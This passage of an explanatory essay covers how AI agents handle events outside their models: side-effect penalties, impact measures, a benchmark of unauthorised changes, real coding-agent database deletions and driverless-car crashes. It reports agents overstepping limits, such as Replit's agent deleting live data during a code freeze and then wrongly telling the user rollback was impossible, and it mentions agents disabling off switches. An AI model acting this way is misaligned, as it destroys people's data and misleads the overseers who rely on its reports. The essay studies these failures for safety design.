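With the first formula, the chance of failure after t explorations is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which stays above one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the action however long it explores. With the second formula, the chance is 1/(t+1), which falls towards zero. The sum also determines how fast the agent learns. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of explorations, URMAX needs polynomial time, but if it grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, learning takes exponential time.

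The favourable case is common when someone has already marked out where to search. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is learning to fly a helicopter, and a designer can divide the space of possible control movements into a finite number of options. Random trials then have a constant chance of finding a useful one, so the sum is infinite. Someone looking for a proof can't count on a constant chance of success, since repeated failure may mean that no proof exists. The agent also receives D as an input, so it must already know how easy the unknown is to discover. Halpern and colleagues conclude that human engineers will have to design the actions for robots whose discovery probabilities are too low.

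### A world bigger than the agent

The learner that stored two averages was too small for its problem. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, think this is usually true of learning systems. Their *big world hypothesis* (2024), quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to Amii, the Canadian institute where Javed presented the idea in 2023, such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. If they are right, an agent should keep learning indefinitely, adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances.

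*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turned the hypothesis into a theorem by placing the agent inside its environment. The paper treats the environment as a computation that can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a pattern in a finite part of that computation. The paper proves that however large the agent is, its situation is equivalent to a POMDP with infinitely many states. It also introduces a test that rewards an agent for continually finding new things it can learn to predict. Standard deep networks struggled to continue doing this, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

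The theorem proves that an embedded agent always faces some limit, but not that the limit matters for a particular task. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game. The computer running it is a tiny part of the physical world, yet further learning could not improve the program's results.

For larger problems, Behdin and colleagues argue that any deployed system that still receives a reward signal should keep learning. They cite Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. With this method, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using a continually learning system to match drivers with riders, and the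 system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

These systems do what the averaging learner did, but continually and with far more detailed inputs. Lyft's system can adjust to the crowd leaving a concert even if no designer has listed concerts. But its designers still chose its actions, which are matches between drivers and riders, and its reward. The two cases are good evidence that continual learning helps when the world keeps changing and the reward reflects the change, but they aren't evidence about events that the reward doesn't reflect.

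*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). On this view, neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow, partly because they favour simple explanations of their data. If so, an agent trained in a sufficiently accurate simulation should be able to act in the real world without further training. The two hypotheses differ on how much of the world's complexity an agent can compress. The answer may depend on the task, since physical laws compress very well, perhaps much better than the habits of a building's cleaners.

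### Would a richer model be enough?

Instead of relying on states listed by hand, an agent could use its *history*, the full record of its actions and observations. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the whole history always satisfies the Markov condition. It contains everything the agent could use to predict what comes next.

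This would help the robot in the atrium. If its camera can see a yellow sign from reception on cleaning mornings, a neural network trained on images and rewards can learn to take the long way whenever the sign is out. If there is no sign but the cleaners come every 20th day, the record of past trips contains the pattern. In either case, the robot could approach 9.9 points a day without being told about cleaning.

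But there are too many histories to learn about separately. Each day the robot either takes the long way, has a good trip by the shortcut, or has a bad one, so 20 days can produce about 3.5 billion different records. The robot needs only one number from them, the days since the last cleaning, which has 20 possible values. The *Smaller Abstract State Spaces* paper therefore concludes that an agent has to compress its history into a small set of states. The designer used to choose what to keep, and now the learning algorithm has to. Some theoretical work assumes that it can. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) covers environments equivalent to POMDPs with infinitely many states, but sets aside the difficulties of continual learning by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner with a broad prior.

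History also leaves some of the lists closed. In the formal version that Behdin and colleagues use, the environment produces observations from a finite set, and the possible actions and the reward function are given as part of the problem. A robot without a microphone has no observation for a ringing alarm, though it may see people leaving. If it has a camera, it can record a ladder as a pattern of pixels. The ladder is then an unfamiliar event rather than an unmodelled one, because the robot can represent it but has no experience of it. This is a gain, since an agent can learn about unfamiliar things if it meets them often enough.

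If a network needed to experience 100 cleaning days in the atrium before it could recognise them reliably, one robot taking the shortcut every day would need 2,000 days and would earn 6,000 points less than if it had taken the long way. Gaining 1.9 points a day after that, it would need more than eight years to make up the loss. A hundred robots in similar buildings, sharing their records, could collect the same experience in 20 days and make up the loss in about a month. But if the harmful event happened once in 10,000 days instead of once in 20, the hundred robots would need about 27 years to experience it 100 times.

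## What happens to the things a goal does not mention?

The parcel robot that set its parcel on an open laptop achieved its goal but cracked the screen. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives a similar example in which a user tells a software agent to get a disk below 90% full. The agent succeeds by deleting the only copies of the user's papers. It may know exactly what is on the disk and what deleting a file does, but its goal covers only disk space.

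### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints that a classical planner could check, instead of trying to define injury in general.

The first, *dont-disturb(C)*, means that any instance of C that is true before the plan starts must still be true after every step. To protect the papers, the user could write:

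*dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f is a file)*

This line covers every f on the disk. Deleting a file makes "f is a file" false, so the statement stays true only if there is already a copy on tape. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started, so it can satisfy all of these constraints by doing nothing, which means that no two of them can conflict.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares the action's effects with every constraint. It may still use an action whose effect would break a constraint if that effect was already true at the start, or if it can prevent the circumstances in which the action has that effect. Neither exception applies to deleting paper.tex, because the file exists at the start and the command always removes it. The planner can copy the paper to tape first, or find another way to free space.

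The comparisons take little compute, but once the planner has ruled out the short plans, it may search much longer for a safe one, or never stop. Dont-disturb also takes priority over the user's orders, so if the agent can free space only by deleting papers that it can't archive, it has to refuse.

The weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, requires only that C be true again when the plan ends, and the user's orders take priority over it. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them will compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds steps to undo its side effects. If most actions are easy to reverse, as in many software tasks, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. If they aren't, the planner may choose a method whose side effects it can't undo, even though another method would have avoided this.

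Weld and Etzioni kept the usual assumptions of classical planning, including that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the only cause of change. The user also has to think of each kind of thing that needs protection. The constraint about tape protects files, but not a colleague's running program that the agent might stop to make room.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discusses the same difficulty in systems that learn from rewards and calls it "negative side effects". It argues that an objective about one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest (quoted in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency*, 2019). An agent might then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

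Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and designers can't penalise all the bad ones individually. But STRIPS predicted that whatever an operator didn't mention would stay the same, whereas someone who writes a goal usually wants most unmentioned things to stay the same, and the agent has no reason to keep them that way.

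### When the goal names one thing out of two

Suppose a robot works 10 hours a day in an office, with x hours on deliveries and y on cleaning, so x + y = 10. A day's work is worth √x + √y to the office, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The robot now spends 4 hours on deliveries and 6 on cleaning. Its designer gives it a goal that names only deliveries.

| Deliveries (x) | Cleaning (y) | Value to the office |
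|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The robot ends up at (10, 0), one of the two worst ways to divide the day. Moving the first hour improves the office's schedule to the best possible split. Moving the last hour does about 37 times as much harm as moving the first did good. A designer who saw only the first move would conclude that the goal was working.

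*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results of this kind. In its model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's goal depends on only some of these attributes. The first theorem is that if the robot keeps improving its score and the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something in its goal, and score higher.

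Losing the unmentioned attributes isn't always costly. If the value of a day were simply x + y, every split in the table would be worth 10. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
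- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually brings the value down to any level, however low. The office example doesn't meet the second condition. Cleaning can't fall below zero hours, so the day is always worth at least 3.16.

The theorems are about trade-offs and assume that the robot optimises its goal as far as possible, so they fit the agent that exchanges papers for disk space better than the parcel robot. The parcel robot gains nothing by cracking the laptop's screen, and will crack it only if the laptop happens to be where it puts the parcel.

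Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is for a person to keep revising the goal. At (4, 6), an extra hour of deliveries is worth more than an extra hour of cleaning, so a goal that names only deliveries is useful until the robot reaches (5, 5), when the person should stop it. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. If it might waste resources without limit, the person can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

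The other remedy is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the office, this would prevent the robot from doing anything new, because each extra hour of deliveries means an hour less of cleaning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

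### Penalising change

*Impact measures* are attempts to do this approximately, without a list of what to protect. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

*total reward = r − β × d(new state; baseline state)*

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state departs from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a vase and an omelette to explain the balance between reward and penalty. A robot can walk round a vase with little loss of reward, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the large reward for the omelette should outweigh the same penalty.

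Their measure, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for losing options. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1. For a new state n and a baseline b, the penalty is an average over all the states s in the model:

*d(n; b) = average over s of max(R(b; s) − R(n; s), 0)*

In the parcel robot example, we can compute the penalty by counting only whether the robot can reach each state at all. The parcel can be on the tray, beside the laptop or on top of it, and the screen is intact or cracked. A parcel on top always cracks the screen, which leaves five possible states. While the parcel is on the tray and the screen is intact, the robot can reach all five. Putting the parcel on the laptop makes the two states with an intact screen unreachable, for a penalty of 2/5, while putting it beside the laptop incurs no penalty. Both places achieve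 the goal, so even a small β makes the robot put the parcel beside the laptop, without anyone having to tell it that the screen matters.

The robot's model must include the screen. If the model records only the parcel's location, there are three states, the robot can reach all of them after either choice, and both penalties are zero. Relative reachability removes the need to list everything that matters, but the state space must still include those things.

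The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the choice of measure.

| The agent compares the new state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | It prevents changes that it didn't cause. In one test, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. |
| The state if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work. It rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break. |
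| The state if it had skipped only its latest action | It misses delayed effects, unless it also simulates what would happen next. |

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid worlds, with a hidden score of 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one. In one test, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. An agent with no penalty scored 0. An agent with a cruder penalty for being unable to return to the baseline also scored 0, because that penalty is the same for any irreversible change, large or small. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

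In the sushi and vase tests, by contrast, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98, and relative reachability with the wrong baseline lowered the score to 0. A badly designed penalty can therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Even the good results relied on the researchers using the hidden score to choose each β, and a designer who doesn't know which side effects matter has no such score.

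*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with other goals the agent might have had. In the version that Turner and colleagues used in 2020, the reward is:

*R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|*

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now, the sum covers N such goals, and λ has the same role as β. The auxiliary goals can be random, because wedging a crate in a corner interferes with so many goals that a few chosen at random are likely to include some of them. In the first experiments, Turner and colleagues found that five were enough. A version of AUP that planned ahead behaved as intended in all five of their grid worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent with no penalty.

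AUP deliberately penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. The drawback is that it also penalises useful changes.

The largest test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agents earned rewards for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells, and the researchers measured damage to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. In a task where new cells appeared at random, Turner and colleagues found that an agent with AUP and one auxiliary goal earned 111% of the reward of a similar agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In three tasks without random new cells, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects, and in the 63% case it also earned less reward. An agent with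 a simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of these three tasks, but it usually earned nothing in the task with random new cells.

These are good results for a method that contains no information about green cells. But the main comparison tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

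Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it isn't safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty compared with that baseline. Their exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid world.

More recent work has mostly borrowed parts of these methods. For instance, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts λ as losses occur. Using overseers avoids calculating Qᵢ for a whole office or codebase, but an overseer has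 to notice that an action is unusual.

### Listing what an agent may change

For office software, a designer can instead apply the strict closed world assumption to permission, by listing the changes a request authorises and counting every other change as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used this approach to test 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

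The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure overstates how often agents completed a task but also made unauthorised changes, because it includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal check passed automatically. Among successful runs with clear requests, the rate was 4.1%. The benchmark doesn't estimate how much harm the changes did.

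Most tests would miss changes to things the goal does not mention, even if they included checks for them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks generally contain only the records a task needs, so an agent has little else to damage.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but according to his post, quoted by LatestLY, the rollback worked.

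Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so the agent's instructions covered what he wanted to protect. The main gap was in its permissions, which still let it write to the live database. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, which affected the recovery but didn't cause the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

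PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026 because of a similar gap in permissions. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the company's coding agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked, but it also had an access token that let it delete the database and its backups.

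The deletion at DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses, had a different cause. On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. He managed his sites with Terraform, a tool that keeps a "state file" listing the servers, databases and other resources it controls. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete. Once Claude Code had the state file, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command to set everything up again correctly. But according to Tom's Hardware, the file also covered the live course site, so the command wiped both sites.

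The main problem here was that the agent misunderstood the system. Grigorev wanted it to remove duplicates, but it treated the live site as something it could remove and rebuild. Telling it to protect the course records would have helped only if it had realised that the command would delete them. Its permissions were also too broad, and Grigorev later added protection against deletion.

The command destroyed two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the database in about a day, according to Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. A rule like Weld and Etzioni's, against deleting anything without a backup, might not have saved the data. Backups existed when the agent ran the command, so a planner following this rule would have blocked the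 command only if its description of "destroy" included deleting the snapshots.

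## What happened when driverless cars met events outside their models?

Most accounts of the deleted databases come from the people involved. Serious crashes of automated cars leave better evidence, because the cars record what their sensors detected and what their software predicted, and investigators can obtain the data.

### Conditions and scenarios

Developers of automated vehicles prepare them for an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend a vehicle to drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing by Alphabet's driverless taxi company to a California regulator, describes a very wide ODD that includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and rain and fog. The main exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

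An operational design domain (ODD) limits where and in what conditions a driverless car may operate, but not what can happen there. A dry city street at noon is inside Waymo's domain even if a sofa has just fallen off a lorry.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no component has failed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

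| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers test that the vehicle really does handle these. | Developers redesign the system or restrict its use. |
| **Unknown** | These do no harm, but developers can't rely on that. | Developers search for these by driving and simulation, so that they can deal with them. |

Developers can only estimate how many scenarios remain in the bottom row, based on how often testing reveals a new one. "Known" means known to the developers, so a known scenario can still be missing from the vehicle's model.

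### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The street was inside the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in. Uber had mapped the route, the road was dry, and the company allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph.

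The system put each object it detected into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane. Under the system's rules:

- When an object's class changed, the system ignored its previous positions.
- An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the system predicted that it would stay still.
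- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The system could still predict that someone would cross there, but only from the measured speed of an object it had continually classed as a pedestrian.

It never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
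| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown an object moving across the road, but the system treated her as a new object each time it changed her class. It usually predicted that a new object would stay where it was, which is the STRIPS assumption applied to someone walking. The class "other" was a catch-all, like the parcel robot's "somewhere else" state, but the system's prediction for that class was wrong for a moving person.

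When the system first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. The system then suppressed braking for one second because Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By then the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph within those limits, so a correct prediction a little over two seconds before impact would have been early enough.

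The list of causes of change was the incomplete one here, of the five lists that a formulation can treat as complete. It did not include a person's intention to cross between crosswalks, so the only clue to such a crossing was the person's movement, which the system kept discarding. Better perception alone would probably have helped, since the system might have predicted the crossing if it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But keeping her past positions might also have been enough, even if her classification had still kept changing. Uber changed its software to keep past positions after the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own assessment, and it covered several changes at once.

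The crossing was a known scenario in the sense of ISO 21448. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage an "anticipated" risk that included the system's difficulty with people crossing between junctions. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such cases, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the fatal crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, so nothing else compensated for the gap in the model.

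### The wrong kind of collision

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided.

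The taxi then hit the woman and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do. It dragged her 20 feet with her body trapped between its wheels (Fortune, 2024). She was seriously injured but survived (Carrier Management, 2024).

Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the side of a taxi, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The most important omission was in the software's list of the manoeuvre's effects, which did not include what pulling over would do to a person under the car. The software was also missing a fact, the woman's location after the impact.

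Better perception would have helped only if the software had also connected a person under the car with the need to stay still. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian moments before it hit something. A rule requiring it to stay put until someone had ruled out an injured person nearby could have prevented the dragging, even without better sensors or a correct classification of the collision. Such a rule would sometimes cause taxis to block traffic after minor bumps.

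In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of a defect. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted Cruise as saying that a car might try to pull over when it should remain stationary, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

The evidence on Cruise is weaker than on Uber because Cruise commissioned the investigation. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, had both Cruise and GM as clients. Koopman (2024), who used that report to analyse the crash, describes its technical part as redacted. Still, the finding about the side impact was unflattering to Cruise and matches the recall. Regulators initially had an incomplete account of the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise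 acknowledged that one of the state's reasons was that the company had allegedly failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

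The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The notice joins these causes with "and/or", so it doesn't show how many incidents each one caused.

A car that misses a closure sign has an incomplete list of facts. It treats the ramp as open, just as the office robot treated the locked east door as unlocked. Better perception or an up-to-date list of planned closures would fix this. But a car that detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else already has the relevant fact, so sharper sensors wouldn't change its choice. Its problem is closer to an incomplete list of criteria for success, although the list may include staying out of closed lanes but give it too little weight.

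Waymo had a similar problem with floods. Its cars could detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to drive through, but on faster roads they might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure.

Waymo's new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it detected a possible one. Freeway service resumed on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. A group of three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back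 traffic. A program that represents police cars only as vehicles would classify this as slow traffic with space beside it, while the human drivers behind the patrol cars understood it as an order to stay back.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The hazard had persisted despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Potter, *Waymo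 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

In ISO 21448's terms, closed freeway lanes were a known unsafe scenario by April, and the June software should have made them a known safe one. The autumn incidents show that it didn't fully succeed, though it may have reduced the number of incidents per freeway mile. "Construction zone" is also a broad category, so engineers may know it well without having seen a particular arrangement of cones, signs and lorries.

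On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. The other was for police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car apparently treated the order as no longer in force once it could not see the officer. This was the opposite of the error in Tempe, where Uber's system wrongly assumed that a moving person would stay still. A rule that an order stands until an officer changes it would have helped, but better sensors would not let a car see through an obstruction. Waymo completed a software update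 for this problem on November 6.

### 841 fewer injury crashes

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. In September 2026 the company reported that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The reported difference was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

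The 185 injury crashes include any that unmodelled events caused during those miles. This is good evidence that such events have not come close to cancelling out the benefits of a driver that never gets tired or looks at a phone, at least in the conditions where Waymo has driven most. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver for an ordinary city trip should give the figure a lot of weight.

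Waymo's safety comparison is much weaker evidence about freeways than about surface streets because, according to the company's January filing, it uses human crash rates for surface streets. A freeway comparison based on crashes would also have missed the closed-lane incidents, since Waymo reported no collisions in them. Regulators could learn about that hazard only by counting the times a car went where it shouldn't. A fair comparison would need the same count for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes.

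An average can also hide a specific gap in the cars' models. Suppose one kind of unmodelled event injured someone once every 10 million miles. It would account for about 27 of the 185 crashes, and the cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Engineers would have to examine the crashes individually to find the common cause.

For events too rare to have happened yet, the mileage gives only an upper limit. If an event occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is:

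*P(none) = e^(−rN)*

If an event happens independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is about e^(-rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A record of 271 million miles without the event is therefore good evidence that it happens less than once every 90 million miles, but isn't enough to tell whether it happens once every 200 million miles or never. The calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, which becomes less certain when a company adds freeways or new cities.

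Unlike human drivers, the cars also share their software. When one person misreads a row of cones, drivers elsewhere are no more likely to make the same mistake, but a gap in the cars' model can affect many vehicles at once. On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes. The harm could be much greater in a flood or an earthquake than in roadworks.

Shared software also makes repairs faster, but a fast repair may not work. Waymo installed the June update on every driverless vehicle in two weeks, and nobody can retrain millions of human drivers that quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another update to the whole fleet, which Waymo made in late 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus would set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that update had failed. Claims Journal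 reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

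## What does a language-model agent take the world to be?

Uber's engineers gave their software four classes for everything on the road, but nobody writes such a list for a *language-model agent*, a large language model that acts through software tools in a loop. The model can describe a woman pushing a bicycle, or a painter's ladder across a corridor, even if no engineer anticipated either. So it is less obvious that such an agent has a closed world, or where to look for it.

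### A loop of text

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent. Suppose someone in the office asks an agent to find out where parcel 17 is and tell the parcel's owner.

1. The program assembles a text from the developer's instructions, the user's request, and a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and inputs.
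2. The model continues the text with either a reply or a tool call, such as a search of the delivery log for "parcel 17".
3. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text. The loop ends when it writes a reply without a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps.

The *context window* is the most text the model can take in at once. At each step the agent has only the text in this window and what the model learned in training. The five lists from the first section are now in different places.

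| List | STRIPS planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | The state | Text in the context window, plus general knowledge from training |
| Objects | Names in the problem description | Any names in the text, or new ones the model makes up |
| Effects of actions | Add and delete lists | Tool descriptions, plus knowledge from training |
| Causes of change | The robot's own actions | General knowledge from training |
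| What counts as success | The goal | The user's request and, in a test, the checking program |

Designers of earlier systems had to write rules of the form "in this situation, do that". *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) points out that a language model instead learns a probability distribution over such rules from internet text. Designers therefore write down much less, but they have no file to check for missing rules.

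The list of actions is the one list that developers still close explicitly. *LLM-State* (2023) plans for household robots in an "open world", where the robot starts without a complete list of objects or an accurate account of what its actions do. But the robot has a fixed set of basic actions, and the method assumes a detector that recognises objects perfectly.

The context window also brings back something like the STRIPS assumption. If the agent reads the delivery log at 9:00 and a colleague moves the parcel at 9:05, the 9:00 entry stays in the window with nothing to mark it as out of date. The model has general knowledge that colleagues move things, but it has to apply that knowledge and check again.

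### Four missing inputs

Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, list what is missing if someone wants to analyse this loop as a Markov decision process. Web pages and terminals return text, and they supply none of the following:

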